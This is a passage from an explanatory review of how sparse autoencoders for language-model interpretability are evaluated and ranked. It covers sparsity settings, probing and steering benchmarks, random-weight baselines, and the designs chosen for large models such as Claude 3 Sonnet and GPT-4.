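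In a larger experiment with 50 features, 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 5, a trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had an error of 4.88. The true dictionary also had the higher error at other L0 values below 11, so a researcher comparing the two on the sparsity–fidelity frontier in that range would reject the correct one. The paper also proves that when L0 is too low, some small change to the correct dictionary always reduces the expected error, so training tends to move away from it.

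Setting L0 too high also mixed features, but the damage was easier to undo. An SAE whose L0 was gradually lowered from 20 to 11 learned the correct features, while one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 still had many wrong latents at the end.

Nobody knows how many features are active in a real language model, so the evidence there is indirect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B and tested them on more than 100 probing tasks. Performance peaked at an L0 of about 200 on both models. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, which the researchers consider too low. But absorption also gets worse at low L0, so the probing results can't show how much of the decline at low L0 comes from this kind of mixing.

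If the right L0 is near 200, the usual comparisons of designs are seriously flawed. In SAEBench, the designs differ clearly in reconstruction only when L0 is below 100, where an SAE can gain the most by mixing features. The experiments on feature mixing compared trained SAEs with an ideal one, so they don't show that any particular design ranked well because it mixed features. In SynthSAEBench, though, matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed best but recovered the features poorly.

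The ranking on probing can also change with L0. On another layer of Gemma-2-2B, JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed about equally well at low L0, but JumpReLU did much better at high L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is because JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent, while BatchTopK has one for all of them. An L0 of 750 may be too high for some latents and too low for others, and separate thresholds can adjust for that.

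They also propose scoring dictionaries by the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, which doesn't involve reconstruction. Latents that mix the same features point in more similar directions, so a lower score suggests less mixing. With the artificial features, the score was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B it was nearly flat over a wide range, so it is better at ruling out an L0 that is far too low than at finding the best one.

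### Early tests with known features

Before SAEBench, researchers had looked for alternatives to reconstruction. In 2024, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues compared SAE designs on models that play board games, where the board state provides a clear set of features to look for. SAEBench notes that the board-game metrics can't be applied to language models.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) compared SAEs with a supervised dictionary on a language task whose relevant features were already known. GPT-2 had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". To answer "Mary", it must track the two names and their order. The researchers used labels for these attributes to build the supervised dictionary, with directions that correspond to particular names and positions.

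In their first test, they replaced activations with the SAE's reconstructions and checked whether GPT-2 could still do the task. In a second version, they kept only the part of the activations that the SAE had missed and checked whether performance fell. They considered failure a fundamental problem but noted that success doesn't show that the dictionary separates concepts.

The next test measured control, meaning how well editing latents could change one name in the model's internal state. For each sentence, the group searched for a small set of latents to remove and another to add. They ignored what the latents seemed to mean, so misinterpreting a latent couldn't make an SAE fail. A separate test measured how well the latents matched the known attributes.

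The SAEs had interpretable latents for the task but were worse than the supervised dictionary at controlling the model. This was true whether they were trained on general web text or on the task itself, although the task-trained SAEs needed fewer changes per edit.

The study also found that training for reconstruction can make an SAE miss a useful feature. When two relevant attributes differed even slightly in magnitude, the SAEs tended to learn only the larger one. Squared error rewards an SAE more for reproducing a larger component, whether or not that component matters more to the model's answer.

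### Interpretability and steering across 90 SAEs

Wang and colleagues ran a much larger test of whether interpretable SAEs are better for steering. They trained five designs (BatchTopK, gated, JumpReLU, ReLU and TopK) at six levels of sparsity on Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B. Each of the 90 SAEs had 16,384 latents. They didn't include Matryoshka SAEs, so the study can't show whether that design, which leads SAEBench's concept tests, is also good for steering.

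For each SAE, they averaged SAEBench's automated interpretability score over 100 randomly chosen latents. They then tried to steer the language model with each of these latents by adding its direction v to the activation x:

x_steered = x + αmv

Here m sets the scale for each latent, for example its maximum activation, and α is the steering strength. They tried six values of α on five instructions, then tested the best value on five more. GPT-4o mini gave each response three separate ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the latent's concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 3 / (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5, and the score is 0 if any rating is 0.

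Average steering scores were low, from 0.133 on Gemma-2-2B to 0.171 on Qwen. Many latents apparently steer badly or not at all, so the group repeated the analysis with latents chosen for their effect on the model's predictions. They made one latent ten times stronger after a neutral opening phrase and measured the change in −ln p, where p is the probability of the most likely next token. If p rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the change is −0.69. They selected latents with large changes in either direction, tried several subsets and kept the subset that steered best.

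The table shows Kendall's τ between interpretability and steering scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| SAEs compared | Number | τ, all tested latents | τ, selected latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90 | 0.30 (0.16 to 0.42) | 0.08 (−0.06 to 0.22) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 30 | 0.22 (−0.06 to 0.48) | −0.05 (−0.31 to 0.21) |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 30 | 0.46 (0.21 to 0.66) | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.44) |
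| Gemma-2-9B | 30 | 0.31 (0.05 to 0.53) | 0.03 (−0.26 to 0.32) |
| BatchTopK | 18 | 0.32 (0.00 to 0.64) | −0.19 (−0.57 to 0.19) |
| Gated | 18 | −0.20 (−0.55 to 0.19) | 0.03 (−0.37 to 0.39) |
| JumpReLU | 18 | 0.42 (0.06 to 0.72) | 0.10 (−0.34 to 0.47) |
| ReLU | 18 | 0.36 (0.03 to 0.65) | −0.10 (−0.48 to 0.29) |
| TopK | 18 | 0.39 (0.03 to 0.70) | 0.47 (0.08 to 0.80) |
| L0 ≈ 50 | 15 | 0.54 (0.16 to 0.87) | 0.25 (−0.18 to 0.63) |
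| L0 ≈ 80 | 15 | 0.35 (0.00 to 0.63) | 0.29 (−0.07 to 0.59) |
| L0 ≈ 160 | 15 | 0.18 (−0.25 to 0.55) | 0.12 (−0.24 to 0.42) |
| L0 ≈ 320 | 15 | 0.18 (−0.16 to 0.52) | 0.12 (−0.35 to 0.52) |
| L0 ≈ 520 | 15 | −0.22 (−0.59 to 0.16) | −0.18 (−0.65 to 0.35) |
| L0 ≈ 820 | 15 | −0.05 (−0.44 to 0.38) | 0.01 (−0.37 to 0.36) |

Across all 90 SAEs, the two scores rank about 65% of pairs the same way. The relation looks strongest in very sparse SAEs and seems to disappear as L0 rises. The intervals are wide, but those for L0 values of 50 and 520 barely overlap, so the decline is plausible. The differences between language models, and between gated SAEs and the other designs, may be due to chance because the groups are so small.

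The average τ at a fixed L0 is 0.17, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.36. This is the most relevant figure for choosing a design, but each L0 has five designs on each of three language models, so 75 of the 105 pairs compare SAEs for different models. Only 180 of the study's 4,005 pairs compare two designs on the same model at about the same L0. The paper doesn't report τ for those pairs alone, so it doesn't show how well interpretability predicts which design steers best.

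The interpretability and steering scores also depend on the same description of each latent, which could inflate their agreement. A language model writes the description during the interpretability test, and the steering judge then looks for the described concept. A latent with a bad description can therefore fail both tests even if it has a clear effect on the output.

Vague descriptions can have the opposite effect. One ReLU latent on Gemma-2-2B scored only 0.57 on interpretability but 1.32 on steering. Its description was "words related to actions or processes in various contexts", which fits almost any sentence. A BatchTopK latent for the symbol pi had a perfect interpretability score but scored 0 on steering, perhaps because pi is hard to work into an answer about something else.

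After selection, τ fell to 0.08. An earlier version of the paper used the percentage gain in steering score instead and found a τ of −0.07. Neither value is statistically distinguishable from zero. The group concludes that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens for the latents that steer best. That conclusion may be too strong, because the interpretability score is still based on the SAE's 100 random latents rather than the selected ones. Some selected subsets could also contain only a few latents, and picking the best of several small subsets adds noise, which pushes τ toward zero.

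A simpler experiment supports the group's conclusion better. They steered with only the most interpretable 10% of each SAE's latents and compared the results with those for all the tested latents. The average steering score fell by about 35% on Gemma-2-2B and 19% on Gemma-2-9B, and rose by 10% on Qwen. Scores fell for 11 of the 15 combinations of design and model. Because the experiment compares latents within the same SAE, differences in L0 or design can't explain these changes.

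### Which designs steer best

The table gives each design's average steering scores from the same study, first for all tested latents and then for the selected ones.

| Design | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.133 → 0.516 | 0.194 → 0.464 | 0.161 → 0.353 |
| Gated | 0.117 → 0.303 | 0.132 → 0.395 | 0.122 → 0.143 |
| JumpReLU | 0.131 → 0.238 | 0.155 → 0.448 | 0.113 → 0.258 |
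| ReLU | 0.142 → 0.280 | 0.183 → 0.364 | 0.140 → 0.393 |
| TopK | 0.142 → 0.301 | 0.192 → 0.325 | 0.174 → 0.300 |

Before selection, ReLU steers better than JumpReLU and gated SAEs on all three models, although both reconstruct better in SAEBench. TopK and BatchTopK do well on both steering and reconstruction. The order is fairly stable between the two Gemma models, with a τ of 0.53.

On the selected-latent score, BatchTopK ranks first on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen, but ReLU ranks first on Gemma-2-9B, and τ between the two Gemma models falls to 0. (Another chart in the paper gives BatchTopK a score of 0.424 on Gemma-2-9B, which would put it first and raise τ to 0.2.) Each average covers only six SAEs, so much of the change in ranking may be noise. Even so, the ranking on the smaller model gives little reason to expect the same order on the larger one.

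### Reconstruction and steering

Wang and colleagues also found that, across all 90 SAEs, those that reconstructed better tended to steer slightly worse, with a τ of −0.24 for loss recovered (interval −0.38 to −0.11) and −0.20 for explained variance (−0.32 to −0.06). SAEs that reconstructed better also tended to be less interpretable, with a τ of −0.43 for loss recovered.

The group attribute this to training SAEs to reconstruct activations instead of to control outputs. Differences in L0 are a simpler explanation. The SAEs had L0 values from about 50 to 820, and denser SAEs reconstruct better but are usually harder to interpret. If they also steer worse, all these correlations would be negative even if better reconstruction at a fixed L0 improved steering. The result is a good reason not to choose an SAE by its reconstruction without considering L0. But the usual proxy is reconstruction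 at a given sparsity, and the study doesn't test whether that predicts steering.

There is also reason to expect that reconstruction quality is only weakly related to steering performance at a fixed L0. Steering adds one latent's direction to the original activation and does not use the SAE's reconstruction. An SAE could therefore reconstruct half of the activation badly and still have an excellent direction for the concept a researcher wants to add.

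SCR and TPP don't penalise bad reconstruction directly either. After zeroing some latents, Karvonen's group add back the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. If R is the combined contribution of the zeroed latents, the edited activation is

(x̂ − R) + (x − x̂) = x − R

The reconstruction x̂ cancels out, so the result depends on whether R contains the unwanted concept and little else. In RAVEL, Karvonen and colleagues don't add the reconstruction error back, because doing so often lowered the disentanglement score by about 0.02. This makes RAVEL more sensitive to reconstruction errors.

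Poor reconstruction still hurts an SAE in all these uses if the missing part includes the concept a researcher needs, since no latent then represents it. But total error doesn't show which concepts are missing, and two SAEs with the same error may lack different ones.

### A necessary condition and a predictor

Karvonen and colleagues call the sparsity–fidelity frontier "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs. Good evidence supports using it as a rough check for failure. In Chanin's test, shuffling an SAE's decoder ruined its SCR and RAVEL scores along with its reconstructions. ReLU, the worst design at reconstruction, also scores worst in SAEBench on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP.

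But a check for failure can be reliable without being any help in ranking the SAEs that pass. Suppose five SAEs reconstruct badly and five reconstruct well, and each of the good five is more useful than each of the bad five. Within each group, reconstruction and usefulness are unrelated. Of the 45 possible pairs, the 25 that cross the groups are all concordant, and the other 20 split evenly on average. τ is then

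(35 − 10) / 45 = 0.56

Among the five good SAEs τ is 0, so this predictor does not help rank them, although it looks useful. A comparison of several modern designs with ReLU can have the same problem. ReLU does poorly on both measures, which produces a correlation. That correlation then seems to justify choosing TopK over JumpReLU, or the reverse, because of a small lead in reconstruction.

Good reconstruction is not strictly necessary for a dictionary to be useful. ReLU SAEs reconstruct worst but do well on one-latent probing and respectably on steering. The artificial dictionary had exactly the right features, even though its error was 79% higher than that of the trained dictionary it was compared with. No study has established how much reconstruction error an SAE can have before it stops being useful, and the limit probably depends on the task. Someone who only needs to detect one concept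 can tolerate much more error than someone who wants to replace a layer's activations with the SAE's output.

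## Comparison with simpler methods and random dictionaries

The rankings so far compare SAEs only with one another. Simpler methods that don't use an SAE have usually worked better for detecting concepts and steering language models. For steering, the gap between SAEs and prompting is much larger than the usual gap between SAE designs. Experiments with random weights raise a further doubt, because SAEs that can learn much less than usual come close to ordinary ones on several of the scores used for ranking.

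### Probing with latents and with raw activations

A probe is a classifier that detects a concept from a language model's activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes work better on an SAE's latents than on the raw activations. They expected latents to help most when labelled data is scarce or unreliable, because a latent that already represents the concept leaves the probe less to learn.

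They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline made the front page. Most of their tests used Gemma-2-9B with Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on 16 or 128 latents, chosen as in k-sparse probing. They scored probes by AUC, the probability that a probe rates a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

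The main comparison simulated a researcher who picks, from several methods, the one with the best AUC on validation data. The group ran it once with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, and once with SAE probes added. Adding a method can lower the AUC on test data. Suppose logistic regression has a validation AUC of 0.90 and an SAE probe has 0.92, so the researcher picks the SAE probe. If it then scores 0.88 on the test data, where logistic regression would have scored 0.91, adding the SAE probe has lowered the test AUC by 0.03.

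With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, this researcher would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly. SAE probes also gave no average benefit when the group cut the training data to as few as two examples or varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. When the group flipped up to half of the training labels, the validation data was unreliable too, so they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression and found that the SAE probe did worse on average.

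SAE probes often did worse on shifted data as well. For eight tasks, the test examples differed systematically from the training examples, such as by being in another language. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English text almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. On a French translation of the text, its AUC was only 0.64, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

Changing the SAE made little difference to probe performance. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs, narrower dictionaries did very slightly better on average, and a higher L0 helped. The group also compared eight training recipes (the seven SAEBench designs, with ReLU in two versions) using SAEs with 16,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs did slightly better when probes used 16 latents, but the trend was not statistically significant. Probes on TopK SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B also did not improve on the ordinary methods.

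Bricken and others reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that a weak baseline may explain this. In their own tests, SAE probes won 2.2% of the time when both kinds of probe read only the last token of a text. On a sample of 60 tasks, SAE probes won 19.6% of the time when they used each latent's maximum over the whole text and the ordinary probes still read only the last token. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7% when the group added an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to attend to.

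In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a post titled "Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research". *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites it among the results that cast doubt on whether SAEs find meaningful features. Seven of the post's eight authors had also co-written the gated SAE paper, so the team probably did not deprioritise SAE research out of hostility to the method.

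### Steering and detection in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering a model toward them. It used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with two layers per model and 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly represented it.

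One of the simplest alternatives is difference-in-means. It takes the average activation on texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average on texts that don't:

v = x̄₊ − x̄₋

A researcher can detect the concept in a new activation x by computing v · x, and steer by adding a multiple of v to x. The method needs labelled examples, so Wu's group used a language model to generate 144 for each concept. To steer by prompting, they put an instruction to include the concept, written by a language model, before the user's request. They also tried LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of extra parameters.

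The steering score ranges from 0 to 2 and is the same kind of harmonic mean that Wang's group used. For each model, the table shows results averaged over the two layers.

| Method | Detection AUC, Gemma-2-2B | Detection AUC, Gemma-2-9B | Steering, Gemma-2-2B | Steering, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.916 | 0.942 | 0.715 | 1.074 |
| LoRA | – | – | 0.639 | 0.591 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.947 | 0.938 | 0.238 | 0.240 |
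| Word counts | 0.920 | 0.908 | – | – |
| SAE, latent chosen by description | 0.745 | 0.645 | 0.164 | 0.166 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.149 | 0.165 |

On detection, most of the SAEs' deficit came from using the wrong latents. For the last row, the group picked the latent that best separated the labelled training examples, which raised the average AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. That is close to difference-in-means, but also about the same as a classifier that only counts the words in a text, without using the language model.

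The latents chosen with labels were better at detection but slightly worse at steering than those chosen by description, so even within a single SAE the best latent for one task may not be the best for another.

All the SAEs in AxBench were JumpReLU, so it can't rank designs, but Wang's steering study allows a rough comparison between the effect of design and the effect of switching to prompting. On Gemma-2-2B, Wang's five designs had average scores from 0.117 to 0.142 before any selection of latents, a range of 0.025. Switching from an SAE to prompting added 0.55 in AxBench. The two studies used different concepts, but this is unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference.

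After Wang's group selected latents for their effect on the output, the designs' scores ranged from 0.238 to 0.516. That spread is about half the gap to prompting, so design may matter to a researcher who already has a good way to choose latents, although the designs' ranking was unstable.

### Steering with better-chosen latents

The published descriptions could be causing the low steering scores. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that the descriptions tend to focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the descriptions with human labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, that users had tagged with topics such as "baseball".

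For each latent in a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma-2-9B, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which it fired. If that share exceeded a threshold, they counted the latent as predicting a tag for that post. They scored these predictions with a version of F1 that corrects for how common the tag is. After discarding latents with little expected effect on the model's output and tags with too few posts, they kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

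The selected latents steered almost as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen say prompting is a hard standard to meet because developers train these models to follow instructions. Their pipeline also worked at a layer they had not used to develop it. They found signs that both sparse and dense SAEs can steer, whereas Wang's group had found interpretability to be a better predictor of steering in sparse SAEs.

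This is good evidence that AxBench's results understate what the best latents can do, but weaker evidence that SAEs can compete with LoRA in practice. Wu's group started from a list of concepts and had to steer toward each one, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 pairs that looked most promising. A researcher with a particular concept in mind may find that no latent for it passes this selection. The LoRA score also came from AxBench's concepts, so the two methods were not tested on the same set of concepts. The pipeline also needs labelled data, which removes one of the main advantages of an SAE over difference-in-means.

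The two papers also differ on how AxBench set the steering strength. Jørgensen and Hansen say it used one value for all latents, and they present tuning it for each latent as an improvement. Wu and colleagues say they chose the strength separately for each concept. If Wu and colleagues are right, the improvement probably comes mostly from the choice of latents.

### Whether the gap narrows with size

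None of these studies shows SAEs catching up with simpler methods as the language model or the dictionary grows. In AxBench, the SAEs' steering score barely changed from the smaller model to the larger one, while prompting's score rose, widening its lead over SAEs from 0.55 to 0.91. Difference-in-means' lead stayed at about 0.07. LoRA's lead shrank from 0.47 to 0.43, but only because LoRA did worse on the larger model.

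The detection results depend on how the latents were chosen. When they were chosen by description, the SAEs trailed difference-in-means by 0.20 on the smaller model and 0.29 on the larger one. When they were chosen by label, the gap narrowed slightly, from 0.03 to 0.02, but results for individual layers vary by more than this change.

Two models from one family are also too few to establish a trend. The SAEs for Gemma-2-2B were also at a disadvantage because Google had trained them on the base model, while Wu's group steered the instruction-tuned version. The evidence on dictionary size comes from Kantamneni's group, who found that increasing the number of latents from 16,000 to a million had almost no effect on probing. Jørgensen and Hansen tested only Gemma-2-9B.

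### SAEs trained on random language models

Comparisons with other tools show how useful SAEs are, but not whether a good score reflects anything the language model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) tested this by training SAEs on models with random weights. A random model has learned no concepts, so SAEs trained on it should score much lower on a metric that measures how well they recover learned concepts.

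They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised copies. In one copy, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the start of the model, and randomised the rest. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so even two occurrences of the same word had nothing in common.

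To score interpretability, they sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A language model described each latent, then judged whether passages had the latent's active tokens marked correctly. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures such as explained variance were also broadly similar for trained and randomised models. (Loss recovered is no use here, because a random model predicts text badly with or without an SAE.)

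A likely reason is that a random network still represents the same word similarly each time. Each token starts with its own embedding, and random layers change the vector without erasing the differences between tokens. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for a single word, and that latent is very easy to describe. The control removes this regularity, so its scores collapse.

The latents' firing patterns support this explanation. In the randomised models, latents tended to fire on one or a few distinct tokens at every layer. In the trained model, they fired on a wider range of tokens in later layers, as we would expect if they represented more abstract concepts, but the interpretability score did not reflect this difference.

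Model size matters here as well. Bricken's group found that interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues later found that small randomised models scored relatively low, but the gap to trained models narrowed as size increased. This kind of test may therefore work on a small model but be much less informative on a large one. Karvonen's group had seen a similar failure with TPP on Pythia-1B.

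### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. They trained three restricted versions of each design:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions are random and never change, but the encoder still learns when each latent should fire.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
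- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine what each latent responds to are random, but the thresholds and the decoder still learn.

The table gives average scores over three seeds for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160.

| Design | Version | Explained variance | Probing, k = 1 | Probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
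| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| | Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| | Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| JumpReLU | Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.704 | 0.843 | 0.722 |
| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.789 | 0.672 | 0.735 | 0.739 |
| | Frozen decoder | 0.578 | 0.694 | 0.790 | 0.551 |
| | Frozen encoder | 0.609 | 0.635 | 0.747 | 0.623 |

The soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

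The paper's conclusion that the restricted SAEs match fully trained ones holds only if we pick the best restricted version for each test. The frozen decoder comes close on probing with one latent but is far behind on RAVEL. The soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. In the paper's significance tests, fully trained SAEs explained more variance in all 30 comparisons, did better at probing in 21 of 30 and did better at editing in 20 of 30. With three seeds per SAE, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the versions perform equally well.

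The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and f the direction of a real feature. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, the two are almost certainly close to perpendicular. The latent can then move to

v = 0.8r + 0.6f

which still has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with r, as the rule requires. But its cosine similarity with f is now 0.6, while two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has almost no chance of coming within 0.8 of a given feature. This is correct, but a latent doesn't need to be that close to be useful for editing.

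They also tightened the rule for BatchTopK to a minimum similarity of 0.95, which limits a latent's similarity with a feature to 0.31. The RAVEL score fell from 0.728 to 0.681, and fixed, uniformly random directions scored 0.562. An edit that changes nothing scores 0.5, so random directions achieved little more than a quarter of the fully trained SAE's improvement. Learned directions therefore do improve the RAVEL score at this layer, although even slight movement from a random start gains most of the benefit.

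RAVEL was not very informative at the two other sites the group tested, because even the best SAE barely edited anything there and a random one could easily match it. Fully trained SAEs scored about 0.51 at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and 0.53 at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, and every restricted version scored between 0.48 and 0.52.

### What a random baseline means for a ranking

A ranking can be right even if a random dictionary scores high. If random directions added the same amount to every design's score, the order would stay the same. But the part of each score that reflects learning would be much smaller than it appears, and noise would matter more.

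In single-latent probing, that part is small. The fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.029 higher than its version with a frozen decoder, and JumpReLU scored 0.010 higher. Both gaps are below Chanin's threshold of 0.035. A test that can barely separate a trained dictionary from one with random directions is unlikely to separate two well-trained designs.

The order of these two designs also changed across layers and models. On single-latent probing, BatchTopK led by 0.017 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, while JumpReLU led by 0.007 at layer 19 and by 0.032 on Llama-3-8B. Subtracting the score of each design's best restricted version does not change the order in any of these cases, but the standard deviations between seeds were about 0.03 to 0.04, so these leads are weak evidence that either design is better.

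A ranking can be wrong if random matches help some designs more than others. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents, some will follow a concept by chance. A wider dictionary or a design with fewer dead latents has more chances of such a match, so it could score higher without having learned better features. To correct for this, researchers can train a restricted version of every design at the same width and L0, and compare how far each design outscores its restricted version. Klotz and colleagues did something similar on image models by subtracting the scores of untrained SAEs.

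The problem extends to reconstruction, where ReLU's last place is the most reliable result. Korznikov's group found that soft-frozen versions of the newer designs, in which every direction is kept close to a random one, explained about as much variance as a fully trained ReLU SAE. When fully trained, the newer designs therefore beat ReLU by about as much as they lose when soft-frozen. ReLU does reconstruct worse, but this alone doesn't show that its latents represent the model's concepts less well.

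### A different order on known features

Korznikov and colleagues also trained four SAE designs on artificial activations with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were active much more often than others. The SAEs had the correct dictionary size and L0. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, so they would have ranked about equally on reconstruction. But TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

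TopK also recovered features best when the group trained the same designs on SynthSAEBench, the artificial data on which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka to be best. At an L0 of 100, the average similarity between true features and their closest latents was 0.83 for TopK and 0.38 for Matryoshka. The two studies measured recovery differently, but that alone probably doesn't explain why they ranked different designs first.

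Training settings are a more likely cause. At an L0 of 20 on SynthSAEBench, BatchTopK explained 80% of the variance and TopK 90%. The two designs are very similar, and BatchTopK reconstructed better than TopK in Bussmann's tests and in SAEBench, so a deficit this large suggests it trained poorly here. Korznikov and colleagues instead credit TopK's strict limit on active latents, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. They found no sign of this advantage on real activations, where restricted TopK SAEs also came close to fully trained ones.

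### SAEs as tools for discovery

The most common defence of SAEs is that these comparisons test the wrong use. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, distinguishes tasks where the concept is an input from tasks where it is an output. In probing and steering, the researcher already knows the concept and can collect labelled examples, so a method that learns from those examples has an advantage. In discovery, nobody knows yet what to label. For example, an auditor might want to find which concepts bias a model's decisions, or a medical researcher might want to find which concepts predict an outcome.

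Kantamneni's study has two examples of such discoveries. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, including many sentences labelled grammatical. The group asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was more accurate than a logistic regression trained on the dataset.

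The other dataset contained text by people and ChatGPT. A latent that separated the two fairly well fired mostly on periods, which led the group to notice that the ChatGPT texts ended in a period more often. A probe trained on this dataset could have learned the punctuation instead of anything about who wrote the text.

Kantamneni and colleagues don't count either case as a win for SAEs, because they could find both faults with logistic regression too. Where it disagreed most confidently with the grammar labels, the labels were mostly wrong, and the probe for ChatGPT text responded most strongly to punctuation. But they had already found both faults with the SAE, so they knew what to look for. They also note that logistic regression gives one direction for the whole task, while an SAE can split the task into several patterns to examine separately. A fairer test would give the two methods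 to different researchers, with a dataset whose faults neither group knew.

If discovery is the best use of SAEs, most existing rankings are little help in choosing a design, because sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL all start from concepts that people have already labelled. Automated interpretability doesn't, so it is the SAEBench test closest to discovery, but Heap's results show that an SAE can score well on it with latents that only activate on single words.

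## Designs chosen for larger models and the evidence behind them

Several teams have trained SAEs on language models larger than researchers usually use to rank designs. They chose different designs, mostly because of results on smaller models, and each team considered its SAEs useful. OpenAI also made a limited comparison of designs on its largest model.

### Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether SAEs would work on a large model. The company's earlier study had used a one-layer model, while this one used Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model whose size Anthropic didn't disclose. The researchers kept the ReLU encoder and L1 penalty and trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the model's middle layer.

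They used training loss as a proxy for quality when choosing the learning rate and dividing compute between more latents and longer training. SAEs with a lower loss tended to have more interpretable latents, although the group had "little confidence" that this proxy was the best one. The loss would also have been a poor way to compare designs because it includes the L1 penalty, which ReLU SAEs are trained to keep low and TopK SAEs are not.

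The main problem at this size was dead latents, which made up 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest. This left about 1.0 million, 2.7 million and 11.7 million working latents. The largest dictionary was eight times the size of the middle one but had only 4.3 times as many working latents.

The ReLU SAEs trained on Claude had latents for concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge and errors in code, and changing a latent's strength often changed the model's output in the expected way. Templeton's group compared the latents with the model's neurons, not with latents from another SAE design. A month earlier, the gated SAE paper had reported that ReLU SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately than gated SAEs on models up to Gemma-7B. The Claude results are therefore an example of a design that worked on a large model despite ranking below gated SAEs on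 smaller ones.

### GPT-4

In June 2024, Gao and colleagues published their TopK SAE for GPT-4, with 16 million latents. They chose TopK because it reconstructed well on GPT-2 and let them set L0 directly. To train an SAE this large, they limited gradient size to keep training stable, divided the SAE into 512 parts that ran in parallel, and wrote code that skipped most calculations for inactive latents. The auxiliary loss for dead latents occasionally produced invalid numbers, so they set it to zero when it did.

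Only 7% of the latents in the TopK release were dead, a smaller share than in Anthropic's ReLU release. This gap is not strong evidence for TopK, because the ReLU SAEs that Gao's group trained for comparison generally had no more dead latents than its TopK ones. Differences in dictionary size, language model or training method could explain the gap as easily as the activation function.

Gao's group also compared TopK with other activation functions on GPT-4. At an L0 of 128, TopK SAEs damaged the model's predictions less than other SAEs with the same squared error. The group was less confident in these runs than in its GPT-2 runs, but the two sets of results agreed.

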